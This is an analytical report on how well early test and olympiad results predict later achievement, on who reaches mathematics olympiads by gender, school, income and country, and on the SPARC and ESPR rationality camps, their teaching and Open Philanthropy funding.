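### Looking forward from childhood and back from eminence

Güllich and colleagues combine the two ways of looking at the table in one number. They count the people who were among the best both when young and as adults, and divide by everyone who was among the best at either age. Let *p* be the share of top young performers who become top adults, and *r* the share of top adults who had been top young performers. Their formula can be rearranged as:

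overlap = 1 / (1/*p* + 1/*r* − 1)

Among athletes, 18% of those who competed internationally as juniors also did so as adults, and 28% of those who competed internationally as adults had done so as juniors. Of all the athletes who competed internationally at either age, about 12% did so at both. The review found about the same overlap for chess players ranked in the world's top ten, and for top pupils at school and top students at university.

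In the doctorate example, *p* is 23% and *r* is 11.5%. The overlap is about 8%, which means that about 92% of the people who scored high or earned a doctorate did only one of the two. In the same table, a high score made a doctorate 13 times as likely. Studies that follow gifted children divide the number of people in both groups by the number of gifted children, while studies that start from eminent adults divide it by the number of eminent adults, so they can give very different impressions of the same people.

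Güllich and colleagues report that, in countries with good records, junior internationals had 49 times the odds of other athletes of reaching senior international championships. Over 70% of senior internationals had nevertheless not been junior internationals, because more than 99% of all athletes had not been.

Some of their figures overstate the separation between top performers in childhood and in adulthood. They report that the top 1% in childhood ability and the top 5% of earners are 99% different people. But there are five times as many people in the second group, so at most 20% of them could have been in the first, even if the childhood test predicted earnings perfectly. Pay is also a poor measure of research, since a mathematician who turns down a job in finance would count as a failure.

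The forward-looking studies are the right guide for filling 35 places at a camp, because the organiser mainly needs to know how likely each admitted pupil is to succeed. Deciding how a whole field should find its researchers also requires knowing how many good people it will overlook, and on that question the backward-looking evidence is a strong argument against relying on camps alone.

### Whether the very best started slowly

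Güllich and colleagues go further, in a way that challenges even the camp with 35 places. They argue that among adults near the very top of a field, the best had usually been *behind* the others when they were young:

- Chess players ranked in the world's top three were 48 rating points ahead of those ranked fourth to tenth at their peak, but had been 62 points behind them at 14.
- Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had less impact early in their careers than nominees who never won.
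- German laureates were less likely to have held a scholarship as students than winners of the highest national science prize, and took longer to become professors.

The best adult performers had also tended to practise several disciplines before settling on one. This wider experience may have helped them find a field that suited them, made them better learners, or protected them from burnout. The review concludes that top early performance "is not a sensible selection criterion" for programmes that want exceptional adults. It recommends looking for pupils who are above average but not at the top and have worked seriously at more than one subject.

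This advice goes beyond the evidence, at least for mathematics and science. The chess comparison covers only 24 players. For the Nobel laureates, "early" refers to the start of a scientific career, so those results don't cover tests at 13 or contests at 17. The choice of comparison group may also matter, because scientists can be nominated partly for their early fame. The nominees who never won would then have unusually strong early records even if early success does no harm. The review does not address this possibility, though it rejects two other statistical explanations, a narrow range of ability and the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, because neither fits the reversal it found.

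The olympiad data are much closer to the choice a camp faces, and they support the opposite conclusion. Every competitor in that sample was already among the best young mathematicians in their country, yet those with more points went on to do more mathematics and win more prizes. A camp that wanted future mathematicians would do better to take the top scorers than pupils who scored slightly lower. Favouring breadth is more plausible as a way to choose between pupils with similar scores.

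### The effect of being found

Some of the children's later success may have come from the help they received. Stanley wanted to help gifted children as well as study them. In 2006, Lubinski and colleagues described summer programmes in which high scorers typically complete a full high school course in three weeks. Kell and colleagues believe that such opportunities make later accomplishments more likely. Neither of the two surveys compares the children with equally able children who were not identified, so they cannot separate the effect of the help from that of talent.

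Attention could also harm students. Dona Matthews, a developmental psychologist who co-founded a centre for gifted education in New York, told Nature (2016) that calling children "gifted" or "ungifted" can undermine their motivation to learn.

IMO medals depend only on points, and the cut-offs change every year, so contestants who narrowly earned a medal can be compared with those who narrowly missed it. In 2000, for example, 30 points earned a gold medal and 29 a silver. Agarwal and Gaule made this comparison for the gold, silver and bronze cut-offs combined. Contestants just above a cut-off were 1.4 percentage points more likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics than those just below, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way. The medal itself therefore seems to have made little difference, although the data cannot rule out a modest effect.

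The separate results for each medal are less reliable. The gold comparison used only 352 people and had a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. At the bronze cut-off, people who narrowly won a medal were 11 points less likely to take the doctorate than those who narrowly missed one. This is more likely to be chance than a real harm, since their publications showed no similar drop.

This test covers only the medal, because everyone in it had already made a national team, and many had presumably had years of training and encouragement. It can't show what would have happened to an equally able pupil who had never heard of the olympiad, or what a camp adds for pupils who already attend one. Identifying talented children early has also become much more common. When Stanley's study started, few American children took the SAT in middle school. According to Vanderbilt University's *a constellation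 of talent* (2015), thousands did by 2015, and tens of thousands attended accelerated summer programmes every year. A camp that recruits from this group today is therefore often not the first to notice its pupils.

### From mathematics to AI safety

None of these studies measured work on AI safety. The participants in the olympiad study most resemble the pupils the camps want, but the study counts only achievement in mathematics. A competitor who took a doctorate in computer science and became a leading AI researcher would appear in it as having no mathematics doctorate and few or no papers. When the economists searched for the medallists, they found 24% working in university mathematics, 12.5% in other university subjects and 18% in industry. The rest had no online profile that the economists could classify. Some of the people the paper treats as lost to mathematics may be those an AI safety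 recruiter would want.

Some of the results may carry over to AI safety, since its technical research uses mathematics and the top 0.01% group did well in software and engineering as well as in universities. The field is also so tiny that people with exceptional test scores could in principle fill most of its posts, though this doesn't show that they do. Even in a small field, employers could just as well recruit researchers later, when they have degrees and published work to judge.

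An olympiad doesn't test whether a pupil will care about AI risk. Kell and colleagues name commitment, interests, values and personality among the things that determine what people do with their talent. When Lubinski and colleagues asked the top 1% group at midlife what made their lives worth living, at least 60% mentioned family and no more than 20% mentioned work.

It also takes many years to find out how well early talent predicts adult research. Researchers followed up with the top 0.01% group about 25 years after the test, and with the top 1% group 35 to 40 years after. Of the olympiad competitors who earned a doctorate in mathematics, nine in ten did so within 13 years of their last contest. For someone whose last contest is in 2026, that would mean by 2039.

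## Who reaches the mathematics olympiads: gender, school, income and country

Among pupils who make a national olympiad team, those who score higher tend to do more mathematics later. Recruiters who search only among contestants miss equally able pupils who didn't get that far, and most American schools don't offer the first contest.

### From the first contest to the national team

The American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) begin the selection of the US team. About 300,000 pupils from over 6,000 schools and learning centres around the world enter each year, according to MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). The MAA is the Mathematical Association of America, which runs the contests. An American pupil has to pass through five stages:

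1. The AMC 12 has 25 multiple-choice questions in 75 minutes. Younger pupils can take the AMC 10 instead.
2. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 15 harder problems in three hours. In 2007, about 6% of Americans who sat the AMC 12 scored 100 out of 150, roughly the mark needed to qualify.
3. The USA Mathematical Olympiad is a nine-hour contest in writing proofs, usually for 300 to 500 of the highest scorers.
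4. The MAA invites the strongest pupils to a summer training programme.
5. Six pupils make the team.

Many pupils never enter the first stage. *Do Schools Matter for High Math Achievement?* (Ellison and Swanson, 2015) estimated that only about 10% of American high schools offered the AMC 12. These tended to be strong schools, so perhaps half of the country's high-achieving pupils could take it at their own school. Even at schools that offer it, entry is usually voluntary, and a typical school enters a few dozen pupils.

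The first two stages mostly use mathematics from the ordinary curriculum, but the third requires pupils to write olympiad proofs. Hardly any American high school teaches this, so they have to learn it elsewhere.

Contests are still useful to recruiters because ordinary tests can't separate the strongest pupils. Only 15% of pupils who scored a perfect 800 on the SAT's mathematics section and retook it got 800 again. The AMC 12 is more reliable. Georgia's 2007 state contest began with 1,440 pupils and finished with a round of written proofs. Of the 20 pupils at participating schools who had scored at least 120 on the AMC 12, 15 placed in its top 30.

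Ellison and Swanson also estimated that in schools offering the AMC, for every ten pupils who scored at least 120, at most one or two others could have done so but didn't enter. Most of the highly trained pupils in these schools therefore take the contest, but its results can't identify pupils who would have reached that standard with a different teacher.

### Girls at each stage

In the United States in 2007, girls were almost as likely as boys to take the AMC 12, but they made up a much smaller share of high scorers.

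| Group, United States | Share who were girls |
|---|---|
| Sat the AMC 12 in 2007 | 44% |
| Qualified for the AIME in 2007 | 22% |
| Top 1% of AMC 12 scores in 2007 | 14% |
| Top 0.1% of AMC 12 scores in 2007 | 10% |
| Places on the US team in its first 35 years | 2% |

The 46 highest American scorers were all boys. A camp that filled 35 places at random from the AIME qualifiers would admit about eight girls on average. If it chose only from the top 0.1%, it would admit three or four.

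Part of the gender gap at 100 points on the AMC 12 probably exists because some able girls never entered. There were 4.2 boys for every girl at that score, but about 2.1 for every girl at 800 on the SAT's mathematics section, which is a roughly similar standard. Other girls may have known the school syllabus just as well but not learned the extra problem-solving. Non-entry can't explain much of the gap at 130 points, because few pupils with that much training skip the contest. Fewer girls had reached that standard. These figures measure achievement, which depends on teaching and practice, so they don't show how ability is distributed.

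Ellison and Swanson, in *Dynamics of the Gender Gap in High Math Achievement*, found that the gap is already clear in ninth grade, when pupils are about 14, and widens by the end of high school. High scorers have to improve a lot every year to keep their rank. Boys and girls differ in how often they drop out and in how much they improve if they continue, and both differences widen the gap. A camp that recruits at 16 therefore chooses from a group that has already lost many girls.

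A girl's success seems to depend more on her school than a boy's does. In 2007 and 2008, the United States sent eight girls a year to the China Girls' Mathematical Olympiad. At least half of those places went to girls from roughly the 20 strongest contest schools, and every girl had at least one schoolmate who had qualified for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. On the US teams for the IMO in the same two years, eight of the 12 places went to boys with no such schoolmate. The numbers are small, and some pupils appear twice. Parents of gifted girls may also choose these schools more often. But it seems unlikely that half of the country's most talented girls attend 20 schools, so many others probably never get contest training.

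Even at schools where eight or more pupils scored above 100 on the AMC 12, boys almost always outnumbered girls among those high scorers (122 of 126 schools).

According to IMO's *Results*, 69 of the 630 IMO contestants in 2025 (11%) were girls. In 2024, 81 of 609 were girls (13%), the highest share on record. The share was just under 8% in 2006. Comparisons with earlier years are less certain because, as IMO's *Timeline* notes, the gender of some contestants is unknown, including 98 of the 486 in 2004.

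A separate contest, the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO), began in 2012 with 19 countries and now draws teams from well beyond Europe. EGMO 2026, held in Bordeaux, had 260 contestants from 66 countries, with Iceland, Nigeria and Rwanda taking part for the first time. It had nearly four times as many contestants as there were girls at the 2025 IMO, so recruiters who want to reach more girls with olympiad training can find them through EGMO.

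EGMO has had no obvious effect on the share of girls at the IMO, which was 9% in 2012 and 11% in 2025. That may be the wrong test, because Animath, the French association that organised the 2026 EGMO, describes its purpose as encouraging girls to study science and making women in mathematics more visible.

### Similar schools with different results

Ellison and Swanson asked why some schools produce so many more high scorers than others. They studied 1,984 ordinary public schools that offered the AMC 12 in 2007, leaving out private schools and those that select gifted pupils from a wide area. From parents' education, ethnicity, income and similar facts, they predicted how many pupils at each school would score at least 100. They then treated the school's true rate as:

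expected high scorers = number predicted from demographics × *u*

A school with *u* = 1 does as well as its demographics predict, and one with *u* = 2 does twice as well. The average school had only 0.8 high scorers, so luck dominates any one school's count. Across nearly 2,000 schools, though, the economists could estimate how widely *u* varies:

- 32% of schools produced high scorers at less than half the predicted rate;
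- 11% produced them at more than twice that rate;
- 1% produced them at more than five times that rate.

If the difference comes from the schools, a pupil at a school where *u* is 2 is four times as likely to reach 100 points as a similar pupil at a school where *u* is 0.5.

It could instead come from the pupils, for example if parents of gifted children move to certain districts. In that case, perfect scores on the SAT and ACT should be just as unevenly spread. They were spread much more evenly, with only 2% of schools at more than twice the predicted rate. Ellison and Swanson concluded that hidden differences between pupils explain at most about a third of the variation in AMC results. This assumes that such differences affect both kinds of test similarly.

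Some of the clustering may also come from pupils motivating each other. To check this, the economists compared results from 2003 and 2007, since hardly any pupils would have been at the same school in both years. Most of the clustering remained, which suggests that it comes from something lasting about the school.

A teacher often seems to be the reason some schools produce more high scorers than similar schools. Twenty unexpectedly successful schools averaged 6.9 high scorers, compared with 1.0 at similar schools, and were much more likely to have a "star" mathematics teacher. At Lincoln East, Leona Penner taught each group of top pupils for four years in a row, over a period of more than 40 years. At Vestavia Hills, pupils could take an extra mathematics class every day before school or at lunch. These are Ellison and Swanson's informal observations, so they don't prove that a new teacher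 or class would have the same effect elsewhere.

### Children from poorer families

Among the schools in the study, parents' education strongly predicted the number of high scorers. Each additional percentage point of local adults with a graduate degree was associated with 7% more high scorers. Schools with more pupils on free lunches had fewer high scorers, but schools in richer areas did not have more once the economists had controlled for education and the other factors. This may be because the few schools in poor areas that offer the AMC are unusual.

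Family income has a much clearer link with who becomes an inventor. In *Who becomes an inventor in America?* (2017), Bell, Chetty and colleagues matched patent records for 1.2 million inventors to tax records. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families below the median income. Early childhood test scores explained relatively little of this gap, so many poor children who did well on those tests never became inventors.

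Contact with inventors during childhood made people more likely to become inventors themselves. The effect was specific to gender and type of technology, so it probably came from role models and personal networks more than from good schools in general. Women and people from poor families were as scarce among high-impact inventors as among inventors overall. If disadvantage had held back only the less promising children, these groups would have made up a larger share of high-impact inventors. Their scarcity there suggests that some of the children who missed out, whom Bell and colleagues call "lost Einsteins", could have been among the most important inventors.

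This is a reason to look for talent outside the usual places, but patents are a rough measure of research ability, and growing up around inventors lasts far longer than a summer camp at 16.

### Equal teams from unequal countries

The 2026 IMO had 666 contestants from 117 countries. Each country can send at most six, even India, which has over 1.4 billion people. India's seventh-best pupil therefore doesn't appear in the IMO results, though she could well be stronger than anyone on a small country's team. IMO lists include pupils from many countries but miss many excellent ones in the largest countries. A recruiter could find those pupils through national contests and training camps.

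Countries also train and select their teams differently. In India, a national science-education centre in Mumbai prepares the team, according to Free Press Journal's *International Mathematics Olympiad 2026* (2026). The encyclopedia entry *International Mathematical Olympiad* reports that selection in some East Asian countries includes several tests about as hard as the IMO, while American pupils start with much easier tests and work their way up.

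Some countries send no team. Ethiopia, one of the most populous countries in Africa, was among four countries that IMO (2026) expected to send only observers that year. Lack of money can keep a country out of an olympiad. In the separate informatics olympiad, prospective members from poorer countries say they need official recognition before they can raise funds, but the olympiad wants to see stable finances before it admits them, according to minutes from IOI (2026), which runs the contest.

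*Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2021) examined the careers of past medallists and surveyed 610 recent IMO participants. Of the participants from developing countries, 66% dreamed of studying in the United States, but only 25% managed to. Money was the main obstacle, ahead of an unwelcoming immigration climate.

Medallists who do move tend to produce more research. The study traced more than 2,200 people who won medals between 1981 and 2000. Those who migrated to the United States were up to six times as productive as those who stayed at home, according to ITIF's *Skilled Migrants to the U.S. Are Up To Six Times More Productive* (2021). Part of this difference may be a selection effect, because American universities probably tend to admit the more promising medallists. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing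 financial barriers could raise the scientific output of future cohorts by 42%, though the real gain would depend on how much of the migrants' success came from moving.

For a recruiter, the cost of a degree is therefore a bigger problem than the cost of a camp. A free two-week camp in California doesn't help a student pay for four years at an American university. A $50,000 scholarship, like those the Atlas Fellowship advertised, would cover at least part of that cost.

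### Two equally able pupils

Maya and Leah are both 16, live in similar neighbourhoods and would do equally well in mathematics with the same teaching. Maya's school has a mathematics team whose coach enters her for the AMC. Leah's school has no team and doesn't offer the contest. A summer camp advertises through coaches, olympiad forums and former contestants. Suppose that:

- Maya has a 40% chance of qualifying for the AIME, while Leah has a 5% chance because she would have to find somewhere else to sit the first contest;
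- the advertisement reaches 60% of qualifiers, 20% of other pupils on mathematics teams and 2% of everyone else;
- everyone who sees it applies;
- the camp admits one in five applicants who have qualified for the AIME and one in 20 of those who haven't.

Maya then has a 36% chance of hearing about the camp, and Leah has a 5% chance. Maya's overall chance of a place is 5.4% and Leah's is 0.7%.

The camp could replace contest results with a set of puzzles and admit one in eight applicants, whatever their record. It could also ask ordinary schools to nominate pupils, which might raise Leah's chance of hearing about the camp to 20%.

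| How the camp searches | Maya's chance of a place | Leah's chance of a place | Maya's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad advertising, contest results | 5.4% | 0.7% | 8 times |
| Olympiad advertising, puzzles | 4.5% | 0.6% | 7 times |
| Added nominations, contest results | 5.4% | 1.5% | nearly 4 times |
| Added nominations, puzzles | 4.5% | 2.5% | 1.8 times |

All the inputs are invented. Puzzles would matter more at a camp that gave greater weight to contest results. Here they make the application fairer but have almost no effect on their own, because Leah rarely hears about the camp.

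### Widening the search

Puzzles are most useful when they don't resemble contest problems. The calculation assumed that Leah would do as well on them as Maya, but Maya has had years of practice at short, timed questions. A longer problem on an unfamiliar subject, with the background supplied, would be fairer to Leah. But AI systems can now solve many such problems, so a camp can't be sure that an applicant worked alone. Discussing the solution with the applicant would help, though it takes staff time.

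Teacher nominations can reach schools that have no contact with olympiads, but the teacher still has to recognise exceptional ability, and schools without a contest may be the least likely to have a teacher who can. Teachers may also favour obedient pupils over original ones. Letting pupils nominate themselves or their friends would avoid some of these problems. A camp could also pay for more schools to offer the AMC, which would find some strong pupils but few at the highest level, because most of the new entrants would have had no training.

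Regional programmes can increase the number of trained pupils as well as find those already trained. EGMO, for example, gives countries a reason to train girls who might not make the IMO team. Prizes probably do less to widen the pool, since they go to pupils who already do well in the contests. The IMO gives the Mirzakhani Prize to the best girl in each of five regions, and the MAA rewards the highest-scoring girls in its own contests. For a camp, the cheapest first step is to advertise to EGMO teams and to national training squads, which include pupils who narrowly missed the IMO, although Leah would still not hear about the camp.

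Free travel removes a barrier for poorer families, especially those abroad, but only after a pupil has been admitted. It can also encourage applications if the camp mentions it at the start of the advertisement. It doesn't help pupils who can't get a visa, so a camp in their own region may be open to people who couldn't attend one in California.

Camp organisers can fairly object that they have only 35 places and already know of more than enough excellent applicants. Contest results are evidence of persistence as well as talent, and trained pupils may find the classes easier to follow. The argument for looking further is strongest if the camp cares how much difference a place makes to the pupil who gets it. Maya already has a coach, a team and other camps to choose from, so a place may change Leah's future more than hers. No study has measured whether it does. A camp could start to find out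 by reserving five places each summer for pupils without a contest record. It would then compare admitted pupils with those who narrowly missed a place, separately for the reserved places and the rest.

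## SPARC and ESPR: free summer camps for mathematically gifted teenagers

SPARC, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, has brought mathematically gifted teenagers to California every summer since 2012. Its offshoot, the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), began as a pilot in 2016. Each takes about 30 students for ten or eleven days and teaches them to estimate, weigh evidence and make decisions, with some classes on AI. Tuition, food and lodging are free. Open Philanthropy spent nearly $10 million on the two camps and their offshoots before it stopped funding them in 2024.

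### From one camp to several

SPARC's five founders were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Andrew Critch, Anna Salamon and Yan Zhang. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* describes what each was doing in 2016. Christiano, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, managed the programme. Steinhardt was studying AI at Stanford. Salamon ran the Center for Applied Rationality, which she and Critch had co-founded, and Critch also worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Zhang taught mathematics at Berkeley. Only Salamon was paid for her work on SPARC, and the camp had no full-time staff. Zhang still directs it and is now a mathematics professor at San José State University.

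The Center for Applied Rationality handled SPARC's money in those years. In 2016 it also ran EuroSPARC, an eight-day pilot in Europe for roughly 20 students and 10 instructors. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* records $120,000 for the pilot, which would probably not have gone ahead without that money.

The European camp took the name ESPR and met in Britain in 2017 and 2018. Jan Kulveit became its director in 2019 and moved its operations to a new organisation in Prague, according to PAIR's *FAQs*. More money arrived in 2022, and the team began to run several camps a year. Since 2023 it has called itself FABRIC. Besides ESPR, it has run three other camps:

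- PAIR, the Program on AI and Reasoning, started in 2023 for students aged 16 to 21. It covers how current AI systems work and mathematical theories of the human mind.
- ASPR, the Asian Spring Programme on Rationality, met in Taiwan in February 2024 and February 2025.
- WARP, the Wandering Applied Rationality Program, is a joint venture with SPARC and met in Oxford in March 2024.

FABRIC lists four camps for 2024, three for 2025 and two for 2026. The remaining two, ESPR and PAIR, met in a 16th-century country house in Somerset. ESPR has almost 400 alumni, according to its *FAQ*, and most of them are still at school or university.

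### Getting a place

FABRIC uses one application form for its two summer camps, ESPR and PAIR, and students can apply to both but attend only one. The 2026 deadline was 12 January, according to *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026*, and applicants were due to hear about next steps by the end of March. ESPR takes students aged 16 to 19 from any country. PAIR also expects applicants to be able to write a simple program from scratch, such as a binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving it. It tells those who can't that they could learn enough within days.

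Neither camp charges for tuition, meals or lodging, and PAIR can usually pay a student's whole travel cost. Staff meet minors at the airport.

SPARC didn't ask for letters of recommendation in 2016. That would have helped a pupil like Leah, if she had heard of the camp.

In 2018, Davey reported that most of SPARC's students had won olympiads in mathematics or computing. According to SPARC, three of its roughly 30 students in 2026 had been to the International Mathematical Olympiad. The camp has not necessarily become less selective, because a student can win a national contest without making the international team. By 2018, Zhang had also tried admitting excellent writers and original thinkers. He told Davey that these students consistently did well and brought something the olympiad competitors lacked. This is only an instructor's impression, but it offers some support for looking beyond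 contest results.

### A day at camp

ESPR publishes an example of a day, which begins with breakfast and comments on the day before:

| Time | Session | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | Bayes | Students learn how far new information should change their minds |
| 10:45 | What's stopping you | They look for whatever keeps them from pursuing an ambitious goal |
| 12:00 | Defense against the dark arts | They practise noticing persuasion that bypasses reason, such as a car dealer's false deadline |
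| 14:30 | Boggle walk | They walk around looking for things they have never thought to question |
| 15:45 | Statistical street fighting | They learn how people mislead with statistics that are literally true |
| 17:00 | Student-led activities | These range from mathematical logic to swing dancing |
| 20:00 | Lightning talks | Short talks, followed by stargazing and, at midnight, mathematics |

Classes are optional, and alumni consistently tell the organisers that classes aren't the point. They are more likely to mention the other participants and the atmosphere. Students set the agenda on the last day.

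SPARC's *Student life* shows a fuller morning, with seminars at nine, ten and eleven in groups of six to eight. Electives and activities fill the afternoon, and a guest speaks in the evening. The session includes two rest days. SPARC made half its classes optional in 2017, and students still filled them. The founders had concluded that conversations after class often mattered more than the class, so they added one-to-one meetings and group discussions to the timetable.

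In 2026, a former trader at the trading firm Jane Street taught a class on markets. The AI safety teachers had worked at MATS, which trains safety researchers, and BlueDot, which runs courses on the subject. Students could also study topology, statistics, type theory (a branch of logic used in programming languages) and causal inference (the study of whether one thing causes another or merely accompanies it). SPARC advertises alumni who have founded valuable companies, but it is unclear how many of them would have done so without attending.

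By 2018 the guests included people from OpenAI, Dropbox, Quora and Open Philanthropy. More recent speakers have come from Anthropic, the payments company Stripe and the investment firm Citadel. Students at ESPR once persuaded the scientist Stephen Wolfram to give a talk online.

SPARC also encourages students to start their own projects, because it wants them to feel able to act without waiting for a school to set the task. One group wrote software to play a version of Minecraft in real life, another built a zip line to carry food between two buildings, and a third folded what SPARC calls the largest origami dragon in the world. SPARC has supported alumni projects as well, including university mathematics contests and help for poorer and foreign alumni applying to American colleges.

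### Learning to estimate

SPARC teaches estimation partly through a contest called the Fermithon, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for working out rough answers from very little information. A Fermi estimate splits a hard question into parts that are easier to guess. The contest also trains calibration, which means being as confident as one's record justifies.

Suppose a student is asked how many pupils competed at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and has no idea. She might reason that the world has about 200 countries, that half of them send a team, and that each team has six members, which gives 600. The true number was 666. She guessed too few countries (100, when 117 took part) but assumed that every team was full, so her errors partly cancelled out.

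She also has to say how sure she is. She thinks between 80 and 150 countries might send a team, with an average of five or six members. Multiplying the low figures gives 400 and multiplying the high ones gives 900, so she offers 400 to 900 as her 90% range. Nine in ten of the ranges she gives with this much confidence should contain the true number.

Her 20 answers together give a fair idea of whether her confidence is justified, though no single answer can. About 18 of her ranges should contain the true number. If only 11 do, she is overconfident and should make her ranges wider. If 16 do, she may just have been unlucky, since a perfectly calibrated person would score 16 or lower about one time in eight. The contest also has to reward narrow ranges. Otherwise she could score 18 without knowing anything, by giving 18 absurdly wide ranges and two very narrow ones.

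Yes-or-no questions need a different score. A common one takes the probability the student stated, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. Low scores are best. Suppose she answers ten questions and gets seven right:

- If she claimed 90% confidence each time, her total is 7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9² = 2.5.
- If she claimed 70%, it is 7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7² = 2.1.

She does better by admitting that she is right only 70% of the time. Overconfidence hurts her most on the three questions she got wrong.

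ESPR's class on Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, uses medical tests as an example. If 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, a test might detect nine of them but also give a false alarm for 5% of the healthy people, or about 50 of the 990. Only nine of the 59 positive results, about 15%, would then come from people who are ill. Many people would guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is.

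These skills are useful for thinking about AI timelines, but practice at a camp can help only to a limited extent. A student gets 20 Fermithon answers marked in an afternoon, but she may wait decades to find out whether her one forecast of when AI will surpass human researchers was right.

### What participants say

Evan Chen attended SPARC in 2013 and 2014 and returned as a counsellor in 2015. In *Things SPARC*, he credited the camp with perhaps a quarter of the life skills he used regularly, and thought most of the rest came from mathematics contests and living in college dormitories. At SPARC he learned to tell 90% confidence from 70%, to drop activities that added little to his life, and to treat his time as worth money. Some classes were less mathematical, including one on posture and another on finding out why you avoid something you want to do, such as exercise. For a class on expanding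 his comfort zone, he learned to climb trees.

Chen thought that many people who had attended both SPARC and the US olympiad team's summer training programme had learned more at SPARC. He especially valued the other students, because he found it hard to become more reflective alone. The social skills classes had no lasting effect on him. SPARC also made him more willing to take unusual paths, such as more or less dropping out of high school to train for the international olympiad. He considered this a benefit, though such a decision could go badly for a less talented teenager.

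In March 2018 he added a warning to the top of his account that it now seemed much less accurate to him, partly because his own views and values had changed and partly because SPARC had "changed direction substantially" since 2015. He didn't say what the new direction was or whether he disliked it. His account is therefore good evidence only about the camp's first few years.

In *SPARC Applications Are Now Live!*, a later participant urged LessWrong readers to apply. The student already knew many of the ideas from the forum, but at camp met people of the same age who took them seriously and acted on them, which made it seem possible to do the same. Because this student was already part of the rationality community, the camp may have strengthened an interest more than it created one.

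Both writers were encouraging others to apply, and a student who had been bored or unhappy would have had less reason to write. Their accounts show what some students valued, and both writers, like ESPR's alumni, say the people at the camp mattered a great deal. This makes the camps hard to reproduce cheaply, because an organiser can put a class on Bayes' rule online but can't do the same with late-night conversations.

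### Who paid, and what they hoped for

SPARC was cheap to run at first, with a budget of about $90,000 in 2015. Steinhardt raised some of that money from companies. That year the Future of Life Institute awarded SPARC a three-year grant from a programme funded by Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to SPARC in May 2016. The money would help pay for a logistics manager, alumni events and travel, and would allow SPARC to build a reserve. Open Philanthropy also wanted to free Christiano and Steinhardt from organising the camp so they could spend more time on other work. It hoped to "expand the horizons of some students with extremely high potential" and was especially interested in making them more aware of effective altruism and the risks of advanced AI. It reasoned that interest in effective altruism would lead some of them to causes Open Philanthropy was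 likely to support.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it couldn't easily assess the camp's impact, because SPARC was young and its students were still at school. It relied instead on its high opinion of the instructors, the students' evident talent and conversations with people who knew the camp. It worried most about the Center for Applied Rationality's management. It planned to ask afterwards about the logistics manager, the time saved and corporate fundraising. For the European pilot, it planned to ask whether the students were good, whether they enjoyed themselves and whether the instructors thought it had gone well. The answers to these questions would not have shown whether the camps had changed anyone's career.

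Open Philanthropy was more direct about ESPR, which it expected to "orient participants to problems that we believe to be high impact". By far the largest grant came in May 2022, two months after the first grant to the Atlas Fellowship, and also paid for an alumni residency in London. Three months later, Open Philanthropy wrote in *Center for Applied Rationality SPARC 2022* that it hoped SPARC's students would take up projects related to effective altruism and to reducing global catastrophic risks. Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)* describes the same grant, but instead of catastrophic risks it refers to longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority.

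Open Philanthropy made two more grants after the name changed to FABRIC, recorded in *FABRIC General Support* and *FABRIC Rationality Camp Programs*. It withdrew in 2024, calling its last payments "exit grants" in both *SPARC — General Support* and *FABRIC General Support 2024*, and gave no reason in either. FABRIC's exit grant was meant to last about a year.

| Date | Camp | Amount | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|
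| 2015 | SPARC | $88,050 over three years | Future of Life Institute |
| May 2016 | SPARC | $304,000 over two years | Open Philanthropy |
| 2016 | EuroSPARC | $120,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2017 | ESPR | $340,000 over two years | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2018 | SPARC | $560,000 over two years | Open Philanthropy |
| 2019 | ESPR | $510,000 over two years | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2022 | ESPR | $4,715,000 | Open Philanthropy |
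| August 2022 | SPARC | $700,000 over two years | Open Philanthropy |
| 2023–24 | FABRIC | $1,436,000 and $500,000, each over two years | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2024 | SPARC | $180,000, exit grant | Open Philanthropy |
| 2024 | FABRIC | $582,000, exit grant | Open Philanthropy |

Open Philanthropy's grants in the table total about $9.9 million, and more than four-fifths of that went to the European team. FABRIC now depends on a grant from Carina Initiatives, a foundation that supports mathematics education. The number of camps listed has fallen since 2024, which could be explained by a loss of income, although FABRIC hasn't said that this is the cause.

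SPARC, now an independent registered nonprofit, costs $100,000 to $150,000 a year to run. That is about $3,300 to $5,000 for each of 30 students, much less than an Atlas scholarship. The 2022 grant was worth $350,000 a year, so SPARC has either cut its costs sharply or used to spend much of its money on things other than the camp. It has $120,000 from trading firms and has appealed for other donors on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, because it doesn't want to rely on those firms alone. The firms probably fund SPARC because they compete to hire strong young mathematicians. Open Philanthropy had hoped SPARC would draw such people toward reducing catastrophic risks, while the trading firms, its main sponsors, would presumably prefer to hire them.

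### How much of it was about AI safety

The LessWrong participant wrote that people around the Center for Applied Rationality had started SPARC to interest mathematics students in AI alignment and effective altruism, and that its focus had since broadened. But the first year's timetable was already broad. The instructors taught what they wished they had known at school and borrowed from the Center's workshops. Statistics, programming and life skills became the main themes. Chen didn't mention AI in his long list of what he had learned by 2015.

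AI was much more prominent in SPARC's application to the Future of Life Institute, which said that career advice would treat AI safety research as "a primary consideration". However, the application promised only two classes specifically on AI's effects on society. The institute was funding AI safety research, so Steinhardt had good reason to stress the camp's connection to it.

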